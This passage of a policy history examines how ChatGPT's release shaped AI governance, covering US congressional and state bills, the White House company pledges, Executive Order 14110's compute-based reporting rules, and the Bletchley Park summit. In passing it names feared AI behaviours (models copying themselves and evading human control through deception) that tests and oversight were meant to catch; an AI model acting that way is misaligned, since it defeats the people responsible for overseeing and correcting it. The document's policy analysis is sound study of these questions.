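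Congressional committee reports show a similar pattern. They mentioned AI 136 times in 2023–24, 83.8% more than in the previous Congress, which implies about 74 mentions in 2021–22. The index's count for 2023 was 48. If the two editions counted in the same way, the other 88 mentions came in 2024. The Appropriations committees, which handle federal spending, have produced more of the mentions since 2001 than any other committee in either chamber, so many of the mentions probably concern spending rather than new rules.

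Mentions of AI in legislatures outside the United States had also begun to rise before ChatGPT's release. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* found that mentions in the legislative proceedings of 81 countries had increased nearly 6.5 times since 2016. The next edition, which covered a slightly different set of countries, found 1,247 mentions in 2022 and 2,175 in 2023. Countries passed 39 AI-related laws in 2022 and 28 in 2023.

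Hearings are harder to compare over time. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024) reports more than a dozen congressional hearings on AI and more than 50 bills in the year to October 2023, but gives no count for an earlier year. Its bill total is far below Stanford HAI's, partly because its period ends sooner and probably also because it leaves out bills that only touch on AI.

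Shortly before ChatGPT's launch, the White House published voluntary guidelines on fairness and transparency in automated decisions, such as those that affect people's rights. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that ChatGPT shifted discussion in Congress and the White House from harms caused by how people use AI to risks from what the models themselves can do. The May hearing partly supports this. Altman and Marcus wanted to control models, while Montgomery defended the older approach of regulating uses.

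### What became law

Congress passed one AI-related law in 2023 and four in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. That is a little over 1% of roughly 390 bills. Congress had passed 22 such laws between 2016 and 2022, including one in 2022 that requires AI training for federal workers, so the extra attention did not bring a surge in legislation. The remaining bills died when the Congress ended on 3 January 2025, five weeks after the end of the two-year period in which Birkland looks for an event's effects.

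*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) cites a lack of consensus in Congress as the reason there is no comprehensive law, meaning one that places broad duties on companies and gives consumers broad protections. This lack of consensus was evident at the hearing, where nearly everyone wanted regulation but the witnesses disagreed on whether to license models or regulate uses, and on whether a new agency should do it. Blackburn also pointed out that Congress had never passed a national privacy law to build on. Congress had at least some political will to act, but no ready proposal that enough members supported.

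A narrower bill did become law in May 2025, when President Donald Trump signed the Take It Down Act. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. Its supporters campaigned with teenage girls whose classmates had used AI to make fake nude pictures of them. The harm was easy to understand and had identifiable victims, and the tools involved were image generators. ChatGPT may have made members of Congress more willing to listen, but it was hardly the main reason the law passed.

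As of October 2026, Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. No federal agency has the power to license a model or stop its release, so nothing Altman proposed in May 2023 has become a federal legal requirement.

### The states

State legislatures did much more, although estimates of the increase from 2022 vary. The most quoted figure, 191 state bills in 2023, comes from *State and Local Legislatures Escalate Focus on Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published by the software industry group BSA, and covers the year up to September. BSA reported an increase of 440%, which implies about 35 bills in 2022, and found that 14 of the 2023 bills had become law. Stanford HAI counted 61 bills in 2022 and 150 in 2023, an increase of about 146%. It first counted 38 state laws for 2023 and later revised the number to 49.

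Both counts show growth, which continued in 2024. Axios' *States are introducing 50 AI-related bills per week* (2024) reported that BSA had counted 407 state AI bills by 7 February 2024, up from 67 a year earlier. State AI laws rose to 131 in 2024, by Stanford HAI's count. Researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University collected 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions from 2023 to mid-April 2025, which ACLU (2026) analyses by computer.

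Most of this legislation did not deal with chatbots. Nearly half of the bills in the February 2024 tally concerned deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. Hatz and colleagues describe state laws passed in 2023 on police use of AI, automated profiling and fake political advertisements, and others that set up groups to study AI. Five states had banned or restricted deepfakes in elections before 2024, and 12 more did so that year. Some of these laws faced legal challenges. Two weeks after California's governor signed one, a federal judge temporarily blocked it because its definition of harmful content was too vague and might restrict protected speech.

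Two state legislatures passed broader bills in 2024. Colorado's became law and required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to prevent discrimination, but the state postponed it in 2025. California's would have required safety tests of the most capable models before release, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying its standards were excessive. OpenAI had opposed the California bill, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government, although Altman had recommended similar tests to the Senate. A year later Newsom signed a milder law, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

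Congress has since argued about whether to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove its own version. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so they stand unless a judge strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

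## The White House, from company pledges to Executive Order 14110

While Congress debated, President Biden used powers that earlier Congresses had given him. On 30 October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's launch, he signed Executive Order 14110, which fills 36 pages of the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, but it has to rest on existing law, and a later president can cancel it.

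### What predated the launch

The White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT appeared. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast these voluntary guidelines with Washington's later focus on what models can do. Also in October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the advanced chips used to train AI models.

The third older project is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that writes technical standards, published it in January 2023. But Congress had ordered it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021, according to the notes in the U.S. Code (*15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*).

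The White House had principles, a risk guide and a policy on chips before most officials had heard of ChatGPT, but it did not yet treat AI as urgent. For *From ChatGPT to executive orders*, a June 2023 CNN report, Diamond spoke to several people who had advised the White House on AI. They called the Blueprint an important foundation but had worried that the administration was not giving AI enough attention.

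### An aide at the keyboard

Diamond describes a meeting in the Oval Office in early April 2023 at which an aide typed prompts into ChatGPT while Biden watched. The aide asked for a summary of a Supreme Court ruling, *New Jersey v. Delaware*, in the form of a Bruce Springsteen song. A few weeks earlier, Biden had joked with Springsteen that the case, which concerned rights to the Delaware River, also gave his home state of Delaware a claim to the singer. ChatGPT produced the lyrics at once, and Biden was impressed. The meeting also covered cybersecurity and jobs, and at the end Biden told his aides that AI should be a top priority.

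In May, an unnamed White House official told Reuters that Biden had "experimented with" ChatGPT. The press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, was more careful on the record. PBS's *White House holds news briefing as Biden plans to meet with Congress* quotes her saying that he had been "extensively briefed" and knew how it worked. Diamond's account, the most detailed of the three, describes staff demonstrating the program to Biden. It fits both descriptions, since Biden could have experimented with ChatGPT by telling an aide what to type. Whether he ever used it alone is unclear.

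Biden's staff chose at least one of the prompts, and they picked one that would please him rather than expose the program's mistakes. But they were not showing him a danger to win support for a rule, and the session was mainly entertainment with a policy discussion added.

It probably did not set the priority either. Diamond writes that AI's importance had already been clear inside the West Wing for weeks. He credits the general surge of interest in ChatGPT with moving AI "from the margins to a central priority". A member of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president, spoke of a "wake-up call" in the federal government and said they would have answered very differently six months earlier. By then, senior officials were meeting about AI two or three times a week.

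Several people familiar with this work gave some of the credit to Jeff Zients, who became Biden's chief of staff in February 2023 and knew the technology industry well. He arrived during the excitement over ChatGPT, so their effects are hard to separate. A chief of staff with no interest in technology might have let the excitement pass, but Zients probably would not have held several meetings a week on AI in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

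Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked on AI in the White House until the summer of 2022, told Diamond that ChatGPT had "democratize[d] the fear". He said the chatbot spread specialists' existing concerns to the general public, and that Congress and the White House then stepped up their work. His view is useful because he knew the earlier policy from inside and no longer worked there, but he left before the launch and did not see the White House's response firsthand.

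### The meeting of 4 May

Biden began publicly pressing companies that spring. On 4 April he told a meeting of his science advisers that technology companies must make sure their products are safe before releasing them, according to DW's news report *AI* (2023), which linked the meeting to the growing controversy over ChatGPT.

A month later, twelve days before Sam Altman testified in the Senate, Vice President Kamala Harris met four chief executives at the White House: Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. Biden dropped in and told them that what they were doing had enormous potential and enormous danger. The official summary, White House (2023), lists three topics for the two-hour meeting: how open companies should be about their systems, how to check that the systems are safe and effective, and how to protect them from attackers.

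ChatGPT does not appear in that summary. The officials responded to a new event with existing documents, asking the companies to follow the Blueprint and the NIST framework. The guest list is better evidence of ChatGPT's influence. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, which were small firms compared with Google and Microsoft, were there because of language models.

### Pledges from fifteen companies

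The first result was a set of promises. On 21 July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight voluntary commitments, whose full text is in White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to:

- test models before release, partly with outside experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks and the ability to copy themselves;
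- share information about risks with one another and with governments;
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that determine a model's outputs, from thieves and disloyal staff;
- reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
- develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated sound and images;
- publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and how people should use them;
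- study risks to society, including discrimination and loss of privacy;
- use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

Altman had asked the Senate in May to require a test of whether a model could copy itself, and the companies now promised to run one. Unlike the licences he had proposed, their pledges carried no penalty.

The promises about particular models covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and the text listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the existing models. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out in a comment (CNAS, 2023) that this excluded GPT-4 and any model no more capable than it. The promises therefore also excluded the free version of ChatGPT.

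Eight more companies joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. For them, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the scope to models stronger than the signing company's own best. This was sensible, because under the July wording a company several steps behind OpenAI could have released one improved model after another without having to test any of them for safety. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the pledges a "bridge to government action", and the companies intended to follow them until regulations covered the same issues.

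An official had told Diamond in June that the government would use "appropriate methods" to make sure companies kept their word. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that it created no such method. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats. They looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, from the 15 companies that joined in 2023 and from Apple, which joined in July 2024.

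The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores probably understate what the companies did. Wang and colleagues gave a zero wherever they found no public proof, but apart from one pledge about publishing reports, the companies had not promised to disclose anything. A company may also have good reasons for not disclosing how it protects its model weights. High scores, on the other hand, may overstate the effect of the pledges, because OpenAI might have tested its models without them. The study measures what companies disclosed, so it cannot show how much the White House changed their behavior.

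### What Biden's aides say moved him

On the day Biden signed the order, Zients and deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed explained the president's interest in AI to the Associated Press (Boak and O'Brien 2023, *Biden signing new AI order*). Reed said Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". He had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog, had seen AI write bad poetry, and had heard voice cloning, which can imitate a person from three seconds of recorded speech. Zients recalled Biden telling him that they could not move at a normal government pace. Biden believed the government had been late to deal with social media, which the senators at the May hearing also greatly regretted.

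According to the same article, Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible — Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, during a weekend at Camp David, the presidential retreat. Reed watched it with him and said that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

Biden's viewing of the film became the best-known story about the order. The headline of the A.V. Club's *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission* presented the film as a cause. The dates make that very unlikely, because the film premiered on 12 July 2023 and Diamond had reported on 20 June that officials were preparing executive orders. The White House's fact sheet of 21 July, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), also described an order as under development. Fortune (2023) noted that it was unclear when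 Biden saw the film and that, according to Reed, he was already alarmed.

The fakes of Biden deserve more weight, since he described them himself at the signing. He joked that on seeing one he had asked when the hell he had said that (Biden, 2023, *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order*), which confirmed what Reed had said in an interview. Boak and O'Brien report that the possibility of false images and sounds led Biden to prioritise labels on AI-generated content, and that he worried about older people sending money after a call from a cloned voice. The order told the Commerce Department to issue guidance on such labels.

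Reed and Zients's accounts still call for some caution, because both men worked for Biden and were talking to reporters on the day of a major announcement, when it helped to portray an engaged and curious president. The White House seems to have liked this kind of story, since a list of press coverage that it apparently sent out, kept by The American Presidency Project, includes Diamond's article with its Springsteen scene. Staff also remember scenes better than memos, so they may recall a dog and a film but leave out a dull briefing that mattered more.

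Boak and O'Brien report that Biden had many briefings on AI. His science advisers discussed it at two meetings, and so did his Cabinet. One scientist showed him how AI could model hundred-year floods, and a Nobel Prize-winning physicist talked about the origins of the universe. In June he met civil society groups in a San Francisco hotel and told them to take as long as they needed. Labour and civil rights groups pressed for rules on present harms such as biased software. Somebody selected almost all of this material for him. The images and cloned voices on Reed's list also came from programs other than ChatGPT, which accounts at most for the poetry.

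A few recollections suggest that ChatGPT made the White House pay attention to AI, but that much of what frightened Biden came from other demonstrations. A diary or an early draft of the order could contradict this.

### How the order's reporting rule worked

Executive Order 14110 covers privacy, discrimination, work, medicine and the government's own use of AI. Section 4.2 contains its main mechanism for powerful models (Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

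The section covers "dual-use foundation models", which are trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters and are useful for many kinds of task. They must also perform very well, or be easy to modify to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws for cyberattacks; and escaping human control through deception. A model counts even if the company has added safeguards to block these abilities.

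Nobody can tell in advance exactly which models will fit that description, so the order also set a threshold for the computation used in training. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual steps of arithmetic), or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The order required Commerce to keep those conditions up to date.

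Companies that were developing such a model, or showed an intent to, had to tell the government about three things:

1. their training activities, current and planned, and how they protected them from sophisticated attackers;
2. who owned and held the model weights, and how they guarded them;
3. how the model did in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or do harm, and what the company had done about the results.

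Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. The rule covered clusters in a single data centre with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Biden compared this use of the act to mobilising for war and to making COVID vaccines. The order directed Commerce to use the act to "ensure and verify" that safe and reliable AI stayed available, including for defence. The act allowed the White House to impose a duty on private companies without waiting for Congress.

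At the signing, Biden overstated what the order required of companies. He said they would have to prove their most powerful systems safe "before allowing them to be used" and share independent test results. Section 4.2 requires companies to file reports, but it does not require outside testing or give any official the power to refuse a release. A company with alarming results would have met its obligation by reporting them and describing its precautions.

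The rest of the order is largely a list of jobs for agencies, with deadlines of between 90 and 365 days. The security jobs came first:

| Deadline | Agency | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days (28 January 2024) | Commerce | Require the reports on large models and clusters |
| 90 days | Commerce | Propose a rule that American cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models |
| 90 days, then every year | Agencies that regulate critical infrastructure | Assess how AI could make it more vulnerable to failure or attack |
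| 150 days | Treasury | Publish advice for financial institutions on AI and cybersecurity |
| 180 days | Defense and Homeland Security | Complete pilot projects that use AI to find and fix flaws in government software |
| 270 days (26 July 2024) | NIST | Write guidelines for safe development and for red-team tests |
| 270 days | Energy | Draw up a plan for tools that test whether models could help with nuclear, chemical or biological threats |

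Companies had to start reporting about six months before NIST was due to issue testing guidance. Until then, the order required them to report the results of any tests they had done on biological weapons, software flaws, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication, so a company that had run no such tests would have had little to report.

### Would ChatGPT have crossed the threshold?

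OpenAI has never published the amount of computation it used to train GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures, estimates about 2 × 10^25 operations. Dividing that by the threshold gives

2 × 10^25 ÷ 10^26 = 0.2,

so GPT-4 used about a fifth of the amount that would have triggered the duty. Epoch AI would have to be wrong by a factor of more than five to change the answer.

The original ChatGPT was further below the threshold. It ran on a GPT-3.5 model, and OpenAI has not published the number of operations used to train that model either. OpenAI reported roughly 3 × 10^23 operations for GPT-3, less than 1/300 of the threshold. GPT-3.5 came between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so it almost certainly fell well short.

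The cluster rule was closer to what companies could already do. A cluster at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second would take a million seconds, or between 11 and 12 days, to perform 10^26 operations, and a little over two days to match the computation used to train GPT-4. Real training runs take longer because no cluster works at its theoretical maximum. Under the rule, the government would therefore have learned who could train a model with more than 10^26 operations, possibly before anyone had started.

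In October 2023 GPT-4 was widely thought to be the strongest model on the market, so the 10^26 rule probably exempted every chatbot available to the public. The July pledges had the same gap, as did the licences Altman had described to the Senate. People who had seen ChatGPT worried about its successors, and officials wrote the rule to cover those later models.

Setting the reporting threshold above GPT-4 has a good defence. Millions of people were already testing GPT-4 every day, whereas reports on planned training could warn the government of a new danger before release. The drawback is that the threshold used computation as a proxy for ability, so a company that learned to train a dangerous model with less computation would have stayed below it until Commerce lowered it.

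The threshold also shows the limits of ChatGPT's influence. Using a chatbot might persuade an official that AI matters, but neither that experience nor Reed's stories about fakes and films explains the choice of 10^26. That kind of rule came from specialists. In July, CNAS noted that a recent white paper on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) had argued for regulating models beyond the current best. Two of the paper's authors came from CNAS. Altman had suggested a compute threshold to the senators as the easiest place to draw a line.

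The order's statement of purpose, eight principles and definitions do not mention ChatGPT, referring instead to the "rapid speed" at which AI is advancing. The principle on civil rights cites the Blueprint and the NIST framework. These older projects are therefore more visible in these passages than ChatGPT is, even though officials said in interviews that ChatGPT had made them hurry.

### Revocation, and what came after

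President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office and less than fifteen months after it was issued. When Birkland's two-year period ended in November 2024, seven weeks before the revocation, the order was the largest federal policy to result from ChatGPT's release.

Another order that month (Federal Register, 2025) directed Trump's advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to write their own action plan. The revocation removed the presidential policy behind the reporting duty but left the Defense Production Act in place, so another president could use it the same way.

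Several policies outlived the order. Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the voluntary commitments, which the companies had made separately. The NIST framework and the chip controls, which rested on other laws, also survived. The Commerce Department kept a small centre for testing AI, which began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute until Trump's officials renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On 5 May 2026 the department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Gold reports in CNN's *'It feels like early COVID'* that the centre had obtained early access to three of the country's most powerful models. This is close to what Biden had wanted section 4.2 to achieve, though the companies now took part by agreement.

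Other federal AI policy in 2026 was mixed. In March the White House published a plan for legislation that began with keeping the states out of AI regulation (Kim, 2026, *The White House has a plan for AI regulation*, Associated Press). In May, Axios reported that the White House's cyber office was working on a framework that would require the Pentagon to test models for safety before federal, state or local governments used them. Trump signed an executive order on AI on 2 June. Industry also stopped at least one plan for a time. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had persuaded the White House to put an order on hold. The order would have created some oversight of powerful models but no licensing system, and OpenAI supported it.

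Later that year, CNN found little agreement in the White House about who in the executive branch was responsible for overseeing AI. In September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

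## The Bletchley Park summit

Delegates from the European Union and 28 countries, including China, met on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the English estate where codebreakers used the first Colossus computers in the Second World War. The meeting opened two days after Biden signed his order. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, had announced it in June as the first international summit on AI safety.

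Sunak's government had been much calmer about AI in the spring. In March it published a white paper that put off any action aimed at the models behind chatbots.

### Light rules, and an old idea for a summit

British ministers had preferred light rules on AI for about five years before ChatGPT appeared. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces this policy through several governments, including Theresa May's, which called it "agile", and Boris Johnson's, which renamed it "pro-innovation". By July 2022 the government had settled on regulating the uses of AI through existing regulators, rather than regulating the technology itself. A medical regulator might check a program that reads X-rays, for example, but nobody had the job of checking a general model that the program was built on.

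Ritchie and his co-authors wrote their history at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. One of them, Anderljung, was also the first author of a 2023 paper on regulating frontier AI, so they had a stake in the argument they describe.

The idea of a British summit was also older than ChatGPT. In April 2018 a House of Lords committee suggested holding a global summit in London by the end of 2019. But the committee was concerned with the ethical use of AI, and it thought talk of superintelligent machines was out of proportion to reality. Its summit would probably have focused on biased software and the power of large technology companies.

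The UK government published its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), on 29 March, four months after ChatGPT's launch. It sets out five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way to challenge decisions. Existing regulators would apply them, with no new AI regulator and, at first, no new law. Ministers expected to later require regulators by law to take the principles into account, but said they would drop the idea if the system worked without it.

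The white paper warned that large language models can produce false statements that seem highly credible, and that a defect in one model could quickly affect every product built on it. It also admitted that no single regulator was likely to have full responsibility for the models, but concluded that it would be "premature" to take specific action.

The British government suggested one measure, monitoring the computation used to train models and perhaps requiring reports on those above a certain size. Its public consultation asked whether this would be useful. President Biden ordered that kind of reporting seven months later, but Britain never made it law.

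The white paper kept the policy of 2022, even though the officials who wrote it knew roughly what the new models could do. This counts against the idea that ChatGPT changed ministers' minds at once. But white papers take a long time to prepare, so officials may have written much of this one before excitement over ChatGPT peaked.

### From building models to testing them

At first, ChatGPT mainly made ministers want Britain to have models of its own. On 24 April, Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. The government's press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, gives ChatGPT and Google's Bard as examples of foundation models.

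The taskforce was supposed to give Britain "sovereign" capabilities and get public services to use the technology, with the first trials due within six months. Ministers modelled it on the taskforce that had bought COVID vaccines. They also wanted Britain to set a global standard for AI safety, but they mostly presented safety as a way to make the public and businesses trust AI enough to use it.

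The emphasis changed within two months. In May, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and London-based Google DeepMind and discussed existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the three executives argued that Britain could lead an international summit. Prominent scientists and executives also warned the public about advanced AI in two open letters that spring.

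In June, Sunak announced the summit and appointed Ian Hogarth to run the taskforce. Hogarth, a technology investor, had written that people were "not powerless to slow down this race". The UK government's announcement of his appointment, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, put research on AI safety at the centre of the taskforce's work. The government later renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce.

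*Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) attributes the British change of course to a sense of crisis after companies released powerful models that generate text or images in late 2022 and early 2023. The study, which takes an approach that stresses the role of ideas in policy, finds that policymakers came to see AI as a threat to humanity and changed their strategy in response.

The order of events in Britain fits her account well. ChatGPT had been out for almost five months before the April announcement, yet ministers still talked mainly about growth and public services. Safety became central only after company heads and scientists warned them of the dangers. ChatGPT probably made those warnings more credible, and it certainly made it easier for OpenAI's chief executive to get a meeting with the prime minister.

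The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, responded to the consultation on the white paper with *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, addressed to Donelan's department. CLTR observed that a lot had happened in AI since March, including growing concern about risks to society as a whole.

### What the governments and companies agreed

The UK government published the delegations' joint text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), on the opening day. The delegations agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether someone misused it or its makers lost control of it. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They accepted that nobody fully understands what these models can do, and promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks.

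The declaration is not binding. Its signatories "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" companies to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous abilities. On frontier risks they agreed to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", which leaves each government to judge what is appropriate. No country promised to pass a law, test a model, let foreign inspectors into a laboratory or stop a training run. The declaration sets a date only for another meeting, in 2024.

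*Ethics and Responsible AI Deployment* (2023) wrongly calls the declaration the first international agreement on AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, had adopted AI principles in 2019 with British help. The declaration was new in that the United States and China both signed a text about the dangers of the most advanced models.

A smaller group met on the second day to discuss testing. It included ten countries, the European Union and the main AI companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that the participants "recognised the importance" of working together on tests, before and after release. This is weaker than the usual summary, which is that companies agreed to let governments test their models before release. Governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders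 evaluate the models, and they planned to invest in the skills to do it. No company committed to handing over a particular model by a particular date, and no government gained the power to delay a release.

The summit's most concrete result was the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Sunak created it from Hogarth's taskforce. The government said its purpose was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances. Ritchie and colleagues put its funding at £100 million, far more than its American or European counterparts received. Ministers had announced the same sum for the taskforce in April, so money that Sunak had presented as a way to build and adopt AI probably went to testing it.

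The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced at the summit that the United States would set up its own institute within NIST, the standards agency that had written the American risk framework. *After the Summit* (2023), a report from the University of Southampton, says that the two institutes would collaborate and that Germany, Singapore and Canada expressed support for the British one. It adds that nobody yet knew where the new body would sit in government or what form the international collaboration would take.

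The participating countries also commissioned an international scientific report on the state of knowledge about frontier AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, agreed to lead it. AI specialists disagreed, so governments needed a shared account of the facts before they could negotiate. The Franck Report had been able to take such an account for granted in 1945, because physicists already agreed on what the bomb would do and only governments and the public needed to be told.

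### How close it came to the Franck Report's plan

Franck's committee wanted the audience to include the governments whose agreement it needed, among them the main rival. Bletchley came closer to that than any other event of 2023. Sunak could choose his guests, whereas ChatGPT had reached anyone who opened a web page. Countries from every inhabited continent sent delegations, including the United States, China, India, Japan, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and Nigeria. Russia was the most obvious absence.

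Rishi Sunak had to argue for inviting China, which some members of his own Conservative Party opposed. His team thought an agreement without China would mean far less, and they did not know whether Beijing would accept. China accepted the invitation and endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

China is not listed among the governments in the testing session, which were the United States and countries friendly to it. Sharing tests among friendly governments would do little to stop the race between rivals that the Franck Report warned of. The governments also did not agree to inspect one another. Each was to see to the testing of models developed in its own country and plan to share the results where it could do so safely.

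The summit met the condition that a demonstration should harm nobody, but it did little to make the danger visible. The delegates saw some prepared demonstrations, and many had presumably used a chatbot. For the worst risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, they had to rely on what experts told them about systems that might exist later. The declaration's cautious references to potential harm reflect this.

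The owners of the technology, most of them companies, also made no offer to give it up. Their executives came to Bletchley to talk about testing models that they intended to release. Cheung (2024), in *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest*, repeats a question from Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the industry, who asked why developers who are able to pause don't do so if the technology might be so harmful. Britain, the host, was also expanding its AI capacity. According to Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023), Donelan announced investment on the first day of the summit that would make British AI supercomputing 30 times more powerful.

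The delegates reached agreement within a day of arriving. The Franck Report had also called for inspectors to track uranium. The AI Safety Institute's staff were the nearest equivalent, but they depended on companies for access.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, praised the institute for moving "as quickly as a tech startup" and said that Anthropic gave it access for testing. His praise is good evidence that the staff were competent, since he had expected a government testing body to go badly wrong. But Anthropic controlled that access, whereas an inspector under either of the Franck Report's schemes would not have needed a uranium mine owner's consent.

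### Critics of the summit, and the organisers' replies

Many critics thought the organisers had chosen the wrong dangers. Cheung argues in her 2024 essay that messier, more mundane problems, such as the effect of generated text on journalism and on how people share knowledge, deserve attention alongside human extinction. She notes that wide public use had given people their "initial clues" to what they were dealing with. They had mostly seen chatbots invent legal cases, help students cheat or threaten writers' jobs. An ordinary user would have struggled to recognise that experience in a meeting about biological weapons and loss of control.

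The organisers could point out that the declaration begins with AI in housing, employment, health and justice and describes fairness, bias and privacy as "critically important". Connected by Data, a civil-society group, noticed that it covered these existing uses and harms before the frontier. But the cooperation that the signatories planned was almost all about frontier risk. The better defence is that Sunak's government had already assigned everyday harms to existing regulators in its white paper, whereas nobody was responsible for the most advanced models. That defence depends on how effective those regulators were, and Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords committee of 2018, expected the white paper to produce little more than "toothless exhortation" from them.

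The companies' influence was harder to explain away. Three chief executives had helped persuade Sunak that Britain should lead a summit, and their firms then sat beside governments in the session on testing. Ulnicane (2024), in *Governance fix for generative AI?*, argues that treating governance as a technical job for experts lets technology companies promote their own interests and lets politicians avoid harder choices. In a London speech before the summit, Sunak said that only the companies were testing the most advanced models and that "we should not rely on them marking their own homework". The institute was his remedy, though the government still had to talk to the companies if it wanted to examine their models.

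Ulnicane also studied work on AI by the OECD and the G7, a group of rich democracies, and found that all of it gave the public a rather passive role. She describes a paradox in which people throughout society use generative AI while a narrow group of technical experts governs it. ChatGPT had let anyone form an opinion of the technology, but the summit gave few people a way to act on theirs.

Ulnicane judges the summit by the standards of Responsible Innovation, a school of thought whose advocates want the public to help decide what a technology is for. Even a well-run meeting about safety would do poorly by those standards. Her criticism is still fair for decisions that involve values and that technical skill does not settle, such as how much risk to accept in exchange for better medicine.

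Sunak's government insisted that it had listened. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes the discussion as "broad and inclusive", and a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament mentions feedback from hundreds of British stakeholders in the weeks before the summit. These efforts were real, but a group that comments beforehand has much less influence than a company that attends.

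### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024, with Britain as co-chair, and Bengio's team released an early version of the scientific report. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI, promised to write and follow plans for keeping the risks of their most advanced models at a tolerable level. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such plans, so these leading companies had less new work to do than the others. As with the White House pledges, there was no penalty for breaking the promise.

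China did not sign the governments' declaration at Seoul. If Bletchley's main achievement was its audience, that achievement lasted six months.

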